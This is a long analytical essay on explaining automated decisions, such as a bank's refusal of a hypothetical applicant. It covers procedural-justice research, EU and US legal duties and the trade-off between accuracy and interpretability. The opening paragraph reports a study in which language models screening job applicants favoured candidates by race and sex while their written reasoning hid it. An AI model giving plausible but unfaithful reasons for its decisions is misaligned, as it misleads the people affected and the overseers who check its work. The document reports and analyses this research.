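In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models realistic details about an employer and had them choose which job applicants to interview. Changing an applicant's apparent race or sex changed interview rates by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female applicants. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this. A rejected man who asked for the reasons would have received an account of his qualifications and experience, and could not have used it to show that anything else had played a part.

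Both studies found the real cause by changing one fact and running the model again. A statement that Ms Doyle would have succeeded with £45,000 is reliable if the bank tested it the same way, but much less reliable if a language model just wrote a plausible sentence about what would have helped. Even a true reason can mislead if it leaves out a second ground for refusal, as in Arunkumar's tests.

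### MacCoun's warning

Long before these experiments, MacCoun (2005), who had worked with Lind and Tyler, worried about what institutions might do with their findings. In *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, he reviewed three decades of work on procedural fairness and concluded that the fair process effect was real and widespread. He also thought the effect made people vulnerable. If a hearing and some courtesy make a bad result easier to accept, an authority can offer both with little effort and leave the result unchanged.

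His example is an American judge who was trying to settle a lawsuit. The lawyers had agreed on terms, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared his client would refuse because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, brought her into an empty courtroom and had her tell her story from the witness chair. She then agreed to the settlement. An insurance executive once asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their claims.

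Neither story shows that the people involved got a bad deal. The settlement may have been generous, and the plaintiff may have valued telling her story for its own sake. MacCoun worries that the method would have worked as well for a poor settlement, since nothing the plaintiff told the judge could change the terms.

A 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this more directly. The experimenter set how much work students had to do. One group had no chance to comment. A second group could comment on a provisional decision, which the experimenter then changed in their favour. A third group was told that the decision was final but that their views were welcome, and the experimenter listened and then repeated the decision. The third group thought the procedure less fair than the second group did, but fairer than the first group did. They also felt they had more control than the first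 group did, although the experimenter had told them they had none.

Under Lind and Tyler's theory, the higher fairness ratings could be reasonable, because listening to people shows them respect even when it changes nothing. The theory can't easily explain the students' sense of control, which was mistaken. Lind, Kanfer and Earley warned that the effect would probably be stronger when a decision-maker hides that comments make no difference. A bank would be doing this if it invited Ms Doyle to "tell us more about your circumstances" and its program ignored what she wrote.

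Critics call the result "false consciousness", a Marxist term for people's failure to see how a system works against them. MacCoun uses the term with some reluctance because it implies that scholars know people's interests better than the people themselves do. To avoid this difficulty, he proposes comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it actually does. Researchers can't make this comparison if they measure only satisfaction or perceived fairness, so they can't distinguish reasonable judgements from mistaken ones. The same limitation applies to the survey that found people more satisfied by an exploitative purpose than by no reason.

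### The replies

Researchers on procedural justice have answered that they recognised this danger from the start, and that knowing how fair treatment affects people helps to expose its misuse. In their view, people who are treated respectfully can still demand fairer results. They think the risk is greatest where an authority divides scarce resources among competing claimants and has its own interest in the result, which is usually not the case in routine policing. This may reassure people about the police, but insurers, lenders and benefit offices largely fit the description of the riskiest cases.

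Another reply is that critics define fair procedure too narrowly. Thacher (2019) acknowledges in *The Limits of Procedural Justice* that defenders of procedural justice include careful attention to the facts and an effort to exclude bias, as well as good manners. By that standard, a bank that misreads incomes has an unfair procedure however well it writes its letters. The definition is sound, but it gives Ms Doyle little protection, because her acceptance depends on how careful the bank seems to her, and she sees only the letter.

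Thacher, who studies policing, thinks even the broader definition leaves out the most important question. Chicago's police chief described his approach as "It's not what you do, it's how you do it". His officers learned to greet pedestrians respectfully and explain why they were stopping them, which he called "selling" the stop. Recorded stops roughly tripled in his first two years. Training officers to explain a stop well does not settle whether they should have made it. Thacher therefore argues that any method of winning compliance needs moral and legal scrutiny, since evidence that it works doesn't show whether people complied because they were manipulated or because they properly respected authority.

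Esaiasson and colleagues doubt MacCoun's warning for a different reason. They quote it as an extreme version of the belief that procedure strongly affects acceptance, but their own experiments found that the outcome matters far more. If even a referendum does little to make people accept a policy they dislike, a government can't easily use a hearing to manipulate them into accepting one.

That is some comfort about policies where people already know what they want. The FCA experiment concerns a different weakness, because the rule changed participants' minds about whether the refusal was correct. They did not need consoling for a loss, and the researchers never asked whether the lender had treated them fairly. An explanation can change someone's mind in this way even if they don't care about fair procedure, so the small effects in the Swedish experiments don't show that people are safe from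 it.

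## What the law says a refused person must be told

In the European Union and the United States, the law prescribes part of what a refused applicant can find out. A bank there isn't free to choose its letter only to avoid complaints, which might lead it to send a purpose letter or a confident statement of its rule. Ms Doyle earns pounds, and Britain has its own version of the European rules, but suppose she lives first in Vienna and then in Ohio.

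### Automated decisions under European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use information about people. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so Article 22 covers Ms Doyle's case.

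The exceptions are wide. A bank may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if she explicitly consents, or if legislation authorises it. In the first two cases, the bank must at least let her get a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. She gets human review only if she asks for it, so it is more like the appeal in the Delft experiment on Kim's loan than the employee who checked uncertain cases. Of the two, only the appeal made the procedure seem fairer.

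Article 22 does not specify what the human reviewer must do, but guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities say the reviewer needs the authority and ability to change the decision. An employee who only confirms that the program ran would not be enough.

Under Article 15, Ms Doyle can ask the bank for the personal data it holds about her and, after an automated decision, for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or the reasons for a particular decision. The preamble mentions an explanation of the decision, but a preamble has no binding force of its own. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since settled much of the dispute in two cases about credit scores.

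### When one company scores and another refuses

The first case began when a German consumer was refused credit because of a score from the credit agency SCHUFA. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts that the consumer asked the agency for the logic behind the score. SCHUFA had only calculated the score. The lender had made the refusal, but might not know how the score was calculated. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the consumer could have been left with nobody able to explain it.

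The CJEU closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (quoted by the law firm Arthur Cox in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*). The agency then also has duties under Article 22, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

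So Ms Doyle would keep her rights if her bank bought its scores from another company and an employee refused every applicant with a low score. She might lose those rights if the employee seriously weighed the score against other evidence, because the decision would no longer be solely automated.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The CJEU did not say in the SCHUFA case how much an explanation must contain, but it answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic facts about her equally. The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand. The agency argued that trade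 secrecy protected the rest of the information.

A court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to tell the woman it had scored. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each fact about her, and scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's answer.

The CJEU instead held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her data it used. The agency must do this even if its system is complicated. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges added that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the result.

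The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that merely fits the result, such as a plausible rule found afterwards. CK could hardly detect such an explanation herself, and the Vienna court worried that organisations might send false information. Under the judgment, an agency that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever trade secrets were at stake. The ruling thus deals with both causes of opacity that Rudin distinguishes, secrecy and complexity, since an agency cannot use complexity as an excuse for failing to explain a decision.

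According to the CJEU, the main purpose of this explanation is to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it effectively. The general right to see one's own data serves a separate purpose, which is to let people check that the data is correct. The court's reasoning does not consider whether the explanation makes the decision easier to accept.

The right is slow to enforce. An Austrian court issued a final decision against the agency in October 2019, but more than five years later judges were still working out what CK was entitled to see.

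### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's right to an explanation leaves out many decisions that an employee makes with a program's help. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of them (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). It lets a person demand an explanation from the organisation that made the decision, if the decision relied on the output of a high-risk AI system. Such systems include many that assess credit, job applicants, students and claims for public benefits. The decision must also affect the person significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

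The organisation then has to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Ms Doyle would learn whether the program decided alone or only advised somebody. The GDPR's wording does not require this as clearly. However, Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A contribution published by the research programme AlgoSoc argues that this may limit the article's practical effect.

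The Act's preamble describes the explanation as a basis for exercising one's rights. The European consumer organisation BEUC wants it to help people challenge unfair, discriminatory or wrong decisions (*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026). Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium, tells companies in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) that high legal and ethical standards can strengthen consumers' trust, but it justifies the right to an explanation mainly as a precondition for claiming compensation or going to court.

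#### What the 2026 reforms changed

It is hard to tell whether Article 86 applies yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and the Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave that date for Article 86. Shortly before then, the EU (2026) adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. The law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the postponement covers only parts of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, and the amendment did not change it.

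On that reading, people have had the right since August. But the postponed chapter also contains the rules for which systems are high-risk, so a bank could argue that its program does not yet count as one. The bank could also point out that, for systems already in use before the postponed chapter applies, the Act binds the organisations using them only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Ms Doyle would be unwise to rely on Article 86 against an existing scoring program, at least until a court or regulator clarifies the law.

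The GDPR has not changed, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the member states' governments appeared to drop this change in an early draft of their position. The governments agreed their final position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Parliament still had to settle its own position before it could negotiate with the governments.

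The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers further rights. If a lender assesses creditworthiness automatically, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her view and request a review of the decision. The lender must also tell her of a refusal without delay and, where relevant, that it processed her data automatically. This notice matters because under the GDPR Ms Doyle has to ask, and she may not know there is anything to ask about.

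### Specific reasons under American law

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending, and Congress amended it in 1976 to require lenders to explain refusals. Under the Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to send an applicant like Ms Doyle notice that it has refused her. The notice must either give the specific reasons or tell her that she can request them.

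Regulation B requires a lender to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. The lender cannot cite only its internal standards or policies, or say only that the applicant's score was too low. According to the official commentary, the lender must not leave out any principal reason, although listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant had lived at the address too briefly.

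The Senate committee behind the 1976 amendment said that requiring lenders to state their reasons was meant to make it harder for them to discriminate, show applicants where their credit is weak, and let applicants correct a lender who acted on wrong information. But the Act does not entitle Ms Doyle to have a human reconsider her application.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied these rules to complex algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm makes them hard to identify. In 2023 it warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from the sample form if the real one was different or more specific. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so the current status of these two should be checked before relying on them. The basic duty comes from the Act and Regulation B and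 applies with or without the circulars.

Outside lending, American duties to explain are patchier. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, covering decisions about loans, jobs, education, housing and other important matters. As passed, it would require an organisation to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, describe how the AI system contributed, and offer a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators later postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 amid pressure to rewrite it. The 2024 text therefore shows what its drafters wanted, but it is a less reliable guide to what a refused person in Colorado can demand now.

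### Which of the six letters would be enough

The table shows how the three main rules would probably apply to the letters that Ms Doyle's bank might send. The entries are judgements, since no court has ruled on these letters. For the two European rules, they assume that she has asked for an explanation and that the letter is the bank's whole answer.

| Letter | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 | Regulation B |
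|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | No | No | No |
| Placebic | No | No | No |
| General rule | Probably not | No | No |
| Causal | In part | In part | Yes |
| Counterfactual | Possibly | In part | Doubtful |
| Purpose | No | No | No |

The placebic letter, which cites the bank's "lending criteria", is almost exactly what Regulation B forbids. The causal letter is close to an item on the regulation's sample form, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", and meets the American rule if income was the only principal reason for the refusal.

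A counterfactual is harder to fit into American law. Ms Doyle might have got the loan if she had earned more or paid off a credit card, and the bank could name either change in its letter. That change would have been enough for approval, but it doesn't necessarily identify the main reason for the refusal. Under the GDPR, the counterfactual letter is the most likely of the six to comply, because the CJEU suggested that form. A letter that gives only an income figure may still fall short, because Ms Doyle couldn't tell from it that the program also used her debts.

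None of the letters mentions the program, so none satisfies Article 86. A combined letter could probably meet all three rules in a few sentences. It would state that a program made the decision without an employee's involvement, that the program compares income and debts with the amount requested, that her income was too low, and that an income of £45,000 would have been enough.

### How the required explanations compare with those in the experiments

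The law mostly requires the kind of explanation that did best in Henning and Langenbach's experiment. A bank that complies will probably seem fairer than one that sends an empty reason. The American minimum is less detailed than the causal letters in the experiment, though, because "length of residence" does not tell the applicant whether hers was too short or too long.

Disclosing the AI's role may make people less willing to accept a refusal. Participants rated a refusal less fair if the letter stated that no human had taken part, although a causal letter removed most of the difference. Article 86 requires both the disclosure, which may annoy people, and reasons, which may reconcile them to the refusal. The shopping platform's purpose sentence reduced contacts with customer support, but a lender that sent only that sentence would break all three rules.

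Fairness ratings are the wrong test of laws that aim to help people challenge decisions. The FCA's experiment with credit card applications is more relevant, and its results raise doubts about the European approach. Of its four explanations, the one that included the algorithm's rule came closest to the "procedure and principles actually applied". Participants who saw it were the least likely to challenge a refusal that ignored relevant facts, and those who saw only a list of the lender's data were the most likely.

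But European applicants are entitled to both, so Ms Doyle can ask for all the data the bank holds about her and for the logic of the decision. The FCA's researchers never combined the full list with the rule, so it is unknown whether the list would have kept people alert to what the rule left out. American applicants get the reasons without the list. The reasons should help them notice that a lender has wrong data, but may not help them notice that it ignored something important.

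A single refusal letter also does little to protect an applicant from discrimination, the original concern of the American law, because she cannot see how the lender treated anyone else. The reasons she receives become useful evidence when a regulator or lawyer compares them with the reasons given to other applicants, a use that none of the experiments tested.

The studies also did not test explanations that people have to request. Participants received theirs with the refusal or shortly before it, but under the GDPR Ms Doyle must know her rights, write to the bank and wait, normally for up to a month. By then she may have borrowed elsewhere or lost interest. People who do write are probably the angriest or the most convinced that the bank made a mistake, and an explanation could affect them quite differently from a survey participant who never asked for one.

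## Weighing legitimacy against accuracy

A lender cannot use a system that is unable to supply the reasons the law requires, however accurate it is. But several systems may meet the legal minimum. Ms Doyle's bank might have to choose between a scorecard that any employee can follow and a program that predicts repayment better but that nobody can follow. The bank may refuse more people by mistake if it uses the scorecard, but those people may find it easier to show that the decision was wrong.

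### Whether explainability costs accuracy

There is no dilemma if the scorecard predicts as well as the program. Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about tables of meaningful facts, such as income and late payments, and she accepts that deep learning has greatly improved image recognition. She argues that neural networks often have no significant advantage on tables over logistic regression, which gives each fact a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. One of her examples is COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. It uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three if-then rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate.

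A complicated system can also do worse in use than in tests. Rudin points out that typing errors are common in COMPAS forms. If each of 130 factors has a 1% chance of being entered wrongly, independently of the others, the chance that a form contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰ = 0.73.

Interpretability can even improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid from messy records, including free-text repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The team made larger gains when it could see how a model used the data, because this exposed faults in the records and false assumptions about them. Most comparisons of algorithms use fixed data, so they would not measure this benefit.

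Newer interpretable methods have strengthened her case. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven types of generalised additive model with seven commonly used methods on twenty datasets. An additive model for loans might look like this:

score = starting value + f₁(income) + f₂(debts) + f₃(late payments)

Each f is a curve that the bank can print, so an employee can read off what an income of £30,000 contributes to the score. A scorecard is a cruder version, with steps instead of curves. Kruschel and colleagues conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" for data in tables, which means opaque models can still be more accurate in some cases.

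In lending they still seem to. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. The best was TabPFN-3, an opaque model that learned from huge numbers of artificial tables and then makes predictions from a lender's past loans without further training. CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the best of the older methods. The researchers scored each method by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen one who repaid. Guessing would score 0.5. In additional tests on some of the datasets, they included logistic regression:

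| Test | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 750 past loans | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| 15% of borrowers default | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25% of borrowers default | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

When 15% of borrowers default, TabPFN-3 ranks about 78 pairs in 100 correctly and logistic regression about 72. That difference would matter to a bank and its applicants, but it probably overstates how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model, because Baesens and colleagues did not test additive models. TabPFN-3 also underestimated the overall default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, which rankings don't show. Logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. A bank could tolerate TabPFN-3's error if it only ranks applicants, but would need to correct it if it also uses the model to set aside money for losses.

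Outside lending, the gap ranges from small to very large. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven datasets with a score from 0 to 1. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and the best opaque model 0.716. On another, they scored 0.358 and 0.974. The paper's own method, a neural network designed to be interpretable, came within 0.064 of the best opaque model on every dataset and slightly beat it on one. However, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that researchers who introduce a method may unintentionally favour it in their comparisons. Ms Doyle would also presumably find even an interpretable neural network harder to follow than a scorecard.

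Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. When the task was to sort cases into two groups, such as loans to approve or refuse, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of the data did not reliably predict which would perform best. So a bank can't look up which interpretable model to use or how much accuracy it would lose by using one. To find out, it has to test several on its own past loans and compare the best of them with the best opaque model.

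The bank could also keep the opaque program and send counterfactual letters without losing accuracy. But neither Ms Doyle nor the bank's staff could inspect how the program judges people overall and ask whether its method is sensible.

### What people prefer

People want explanations when they don't have to give anything up to get them. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. In samples representative of the United States and Britain, participants on average rated it more than moderately important that people could understand an AI's decisions. They cared most when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce. In another study, participants thought explanations were nearly as important for an AI that was 90% accurate as for one that was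 60% accurate.

Nussberger and colleagues then had people trade accuracy against explainability on a slider. One end stood for an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable", and the other for the reverse. The scenarios included hiring, insurance claims and flu vaccines. In both studies that used the slider, the average answer favoured accuracy, and more so when stakes were high, though the effect of the stakes was tiny in the larger study. The overall preference for accuracy was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many answers must have favoured explainability.

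The slider also presented an unrealistic choice. Nobody would use a completely inaccurate AI, and someone who moves the slider away from that end might still give up one or two points of accuracy for an explanation. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions may have made accuracy more attractive by defining it in terms of making fewer mistakes.

The survey of American job seekers by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt allows a rough estimate of how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. Offering an explanation raised a hiring system's chance of being chosen by 12.8 percentage points, while cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5 points. If each point of that cut was worth the same, an explanation was worth a cut of 12.8 ÷ 28.5 × 20 ≈ 9 points. By this estimate, job seekers would accept a system that wrongly rejected 19% of qualified applicants instead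 of 10% if it came with an explanation. This is a much larger concession than the slider results suggest, although some job seekers may have wanted the explanation because they expected it to help them overturn mistakes.

#### Two citizens' juries

Surveys record quick reactions. For a more considered view, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. Each brought together 18 members of the public for five days to question experts, discuss four scenarios and vote. In every scenario, they chose between three systems:

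- **System A** gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert.
- **System B** gave a partial explanation and was as accurate as an expert.
- **System C** gave no explanation but was more accurate than an expert.

The 36 jurors voted as follows:

| Scenario | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
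| Selecting job candidates | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that people may value explanations less in health care than elsewhere. The jurors' reasons suggest that the scenarios also differed in whether jurors pictured someone being refused. A stroke diagnosis doesn't involve a refusal. A kidney match leaves other patients waiting, but the jurors seem to have thought mainly about the patient who gets the kidney. One group said, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In the recruitment scenario, they thought about people who don't get the job and wanted them to know how to improve. A juror who imagined being passed over for a kidney for the third time might have voted differently. If so, how much people value an explanation depends on whether they picture good news or a refusal, and Ms Doyle's case is like that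 of the job candidates.

Some jurors also questioned what accuracy meant outside medicine. They thought the data on offenders and job candidates was more subjective than medical data. A system trained on past hiring decisions can be accurate only in the sense that it agrees with the people who made them.

The experts may have influenced the votes. In the health scenarios, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supports stroke patients. In the other scenarios, they heard from people who would use the system, such as recruiters, but not from a refused job candidate. The organisers also chose the systems' accuracy to make the options clearly different, so a bank cannot infer from the votes what jurors would think of a small loss of accuracy.

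### Counting the wrongful refusals that remain

Preferences don't settle which system treats applicants better. An accurate system makes fewer mistakes, but an explainable one may help people get mistakes corrected, so a fair comparison counts the mistakes left at the end. Let e be the share of applicants whom a system wrongly refuses, and r the share of those refusals that the bank puts right after a challenge. The share of applicants left with a wrongful refusal is then:

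e × (1 − r)

In this invented case, 10,000 people apply to a bank that is choosing between two systems.

| | Opaque system | Explainable system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 800 | 900 |
| Share corrected | 10% | 30% |
| Number corrected | 80 | 270 |
| Wrongful refusals left | 720 | 630 |

The explainable system makes 100 more mistakes but leaves 90 fewer uncorrected. It leaves fewer than the other system's 720 as long as the bank corrects more than 20% of its 900 wrongful refusals. If explanations made no difference and the bank corrected 10% under either system, the explainable one would leave 810. If explanations made people less likely to challenge a refusal, and the share corrected fell to 5%, it would leave 855.

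That last possibility is realistic, as the FCA's experiment with credit card applications found. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) likewise warns that a convincing but poorly chosen explanation can lead people to follow flawed outputs that harm them. Suppose the bank corrected a mistake only when the applicant objected and knew why. At the FCA's rates for a lender that ignored relevant facts (31% with the plain list of data, 14% with the fullest explanation), the explainable system would leave 621 wrongful refusals with the list and 774 with the fullest explanation, compared with 720 under the opaque system. The wording of the letter could therefore matter more than the bank's choice of system.

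The share corrected is the share of wrongly refused people who challenge multiplied by the share of their challenges that succeed. A correction rate of 30% could mean that 40% challenge and 75% of them win. If only 15% challenge, the rate can't exceed 15%, and the explainable system does worse however good its explanations are. Explanations that people must request, appeals that take months and reviewers who cannot overrule the program all lower the rate. A wider gap in accuracy also raises the correction rate needed. If the opaque system made only 500 wrongful refusals, the bank would have to correct half of the explainable system's 900 to match it.

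#### What the rule leaves out

The rule ignores wrongful approvals, meaning loans to people who can't repay them, which harm the bank and often the borrower too. Hardly anyone challenges an approval, so almost all of these mistakes stand, and their number depends on the system's accuracy. Suppose the explainable system makes 50 more wrongful approvals than the opaque one. Its 90 fewer wrongful refusals then outweigh them only if a wrongful approval is less than 90 ÷ 50 = 1.8 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Lenient reviewers would add more wrongful approvals by reversing some correct refusals.

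Reviews also cost money. If explanations lead to 1,000 extra challenges, many of them hopeless, and each costs £40 to review, the bank pays £40,000. That is about £440 for each of the 90 wrongful refusals avoided. The bank might prevent more mistakes by spending that money on better data.

The rule assigns no value to acceptance itself. Accepting a correct refusal benefits Ms Doyle somewhat, because she can make other plans, but the bank gets no credit for this under the rule. Accepting a wrongful refusal lowers r, so it counts as a harm. An institution that wanted to include the value of acceptance should therefore add it only for correct refusals.

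The rule also leaves out who gets corrections. People with time, confidence and good English probably challenge more often, so two systems could leave the same number of wrongful refusals but distribute them very differently. The rule also understates the benefit of appeals, because it leaves out what a bank learns from them. If ten successful appeals all concern second jobs, the bank can fix its program for everyone, including people who never appealed, and e will fall the following year.

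The hardest practical problem is estimating e. A bank sees whether people repay only if it lends to them. Credit researchers call this reject inference, and Baesens and colleagues list it among the field's long-standing challenges. The bank could lend to a small random sample of people it would otherwise refuse, or have experienced staff reassess some refusals without seeing the score. It would also have to decide what makes a refusal wrongful, because even a careful lender will turn away some people who would have repaid. That decision is easier for a state benefit because the law defines who is entitled to it.

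### Whether institutions owe people an explanation

The comparison rule treats explanations as a tool for correcting mistakes. Those who put accuracy first would agree, but add that the tool often isn't worth the loss of accuracy. Van der Veer and colleagues note that if explainability raises the chance of error, the person affected may not consider it a good thing. They argue that a universal right to explanations could conflict with people's preferences and best interests, especially where a good explanation requires giving up accuracy. The argument is strongest where a mistake is deadly and the patient could do little with the reasons.

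One objection concerns what Nussberger and colleagues, following the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, call "intellectual debt", the risk that builds up when people use answers they don't understand. If no one knows why a drug works, doctors may not foresee that taking it with another drug is dangerous. Similarly, a credit model may be accurate until the economy changes, and a bank that doesn't know what the model relies on can't tell when to stop trusting it. This objection is still about accuracy, but over a longer period than a test on past loans covers.

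Another objection is that people have a claim to reasons even when the reasons don't change any decision. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases this claim on an interest in informed self-advocacy, meaning people's ability to represent their interests and values to those who decide about them. People need to know an institution's rules beforehand so they can plan, and need to know afterwards how it applied them so they can hold it to account. Her argument doesn't depend on whether explanations make people accept refusals, so the causal letter would serve its purpose even if Ms Doyle read it, was furious and moved her savings to another bank.

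Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, compare several theories of why a litigant should be able to contest what an AI system tells a court. On a utilitarian theory, contesting is valuable because it corrects errors, much as in the comparison rule. On a dignity-based theory, it is also valuable in itself, because a court that lets people answer the case against them respects them as rational, autonomous agents. On a relational theory, litigants are social beings for whom treatment by others matters. This resembles Lind and Tyler's account, but it concerns what courts owe people, regardless of how they feel. Metikoš and van Domselaar think a relational theory may best protect litigants, since it takes into account whether they can use the right to contest in practice.

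These theories matter most when an explanation is reassuring but false. Metikoš and van Domselaar ask whether an explanation must be faithful to how the system works or may be a plausible approximation. Someone who cared only about acceptance could settle for the approximation. For someone concerned with dignity, a false explanation is worse than none, because a litigant who argues against a reason that played no part in the decision wastes her effort.

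Supporters of a right to reasons have to say how much accuracy they would give up for it. Suppose the bank in the invented case corrects 10% of wrongful refusals under either system. Everyone refused by the explainable system gets proper reasons, but 90 more people are left without a loan they should have had. It is hard to tell those 90 people that the bank respected their dignity, and it would be harder to tell 900. Treating the right as absolute would require the bank to accept any loss of accuracy, so the more plausible versions treat it as a strong claim that a large enough loss can outweigh. These versions differ from the accuracy-first position in degree.

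An interpretable model may also fail to give people what they are owed. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that technical details alone don't give a credit applicant knowledge she can act on, and that the law should look for justification. It cites research in which people shown several standard types of technical explanation were unsure what to make of them, and in which tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the reasoning they were used to. Ms Doyle can see from a scorecard that her income earned 12 points and that she needed 20, but not why income should count for so much. She might reasonably want the bank to defend that weighting.

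### Whether machines should meet a higher standard than people

People don't understand their own decisions very well either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and three colleagues review evidence that human decisions are often opaque and worry that regulators demand more of algorithms than any human could provide. When a loan officer refuses somebody, people ask for her reasons, such as the applicant's low income, rather than an account of how her brain worked, and judge whether those reasons are good. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should give the same kind of explanation, and that accounts of a program's internal structure are usually irrelevant. So their concern about a double standard doesn't count against explanations in general, and they would probably accept Ms Doyle's causal letter.

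Günther and Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* that a double standard is sometimes justified, as in automated transport. In lending, at least two differences between people and programs support this view. A biased loan officer affects the few hundred people she sees, whereas a faulty program applies the same fault to every applicant, so finding it is worth more effort. People also know roughly how other people go wrong, so they have more grounds to trust a reason from a person than the same reason from a machine. A language model may give the same reasons as a loan officer while relying on something else, but a bank can test for this by changing one fact and running the program again, which it can't do with an employee. Since the test is easy to run, it seems reasonable to require it.

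The opacity of human decisions doesn't excuse the people in charge, either. Nussberger and colleagues recall that officials blamed a "very complex algorithm" when a scheme for distributing Covid-19 vaccines placed administrators ahead of frontline staff. The algorithm was a fairly simple formula that someone had written by hand.

### Opaque advice for a human decision-maker

A compromise would let opaque tools inform a decision but not replace a decision-maker who can give reasons for it. Courts already come close to this. The European Convention on Human Rights entitles litigants to a reasoned judgment, and Metikoš and van Domselaar report that most AI for courts assists judges instead of replacing them. Sweden uses a tool to predict whether inmates will reoffend, and a Dutch court has tried a language model that helps judges write criminal verdicts. The judge remains responsible and must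 give reasons that the defendant can challenge on appeal.

The compromise is weak because the stated reasons may not be the real ones. A judge who has seen a high risk score can give acceptable reasons for a long sentence without mentioning the score, and perhaps without noticing its influence. If a language model also drafts those reasons, the arrangement may preserve little of the human reasoning it was supposed to protect.

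An opaque score is also hard to combine with other knowledge. The COMPAS score doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who assumes that it does will give the seriousness of the crime too little weight. Likewise, an employee who hears about Ms Doyle's second job can't adjust her score sensibly without knowing whether the score already reflects it. To inform its users well, a tool has to show at least which facts went into the score.

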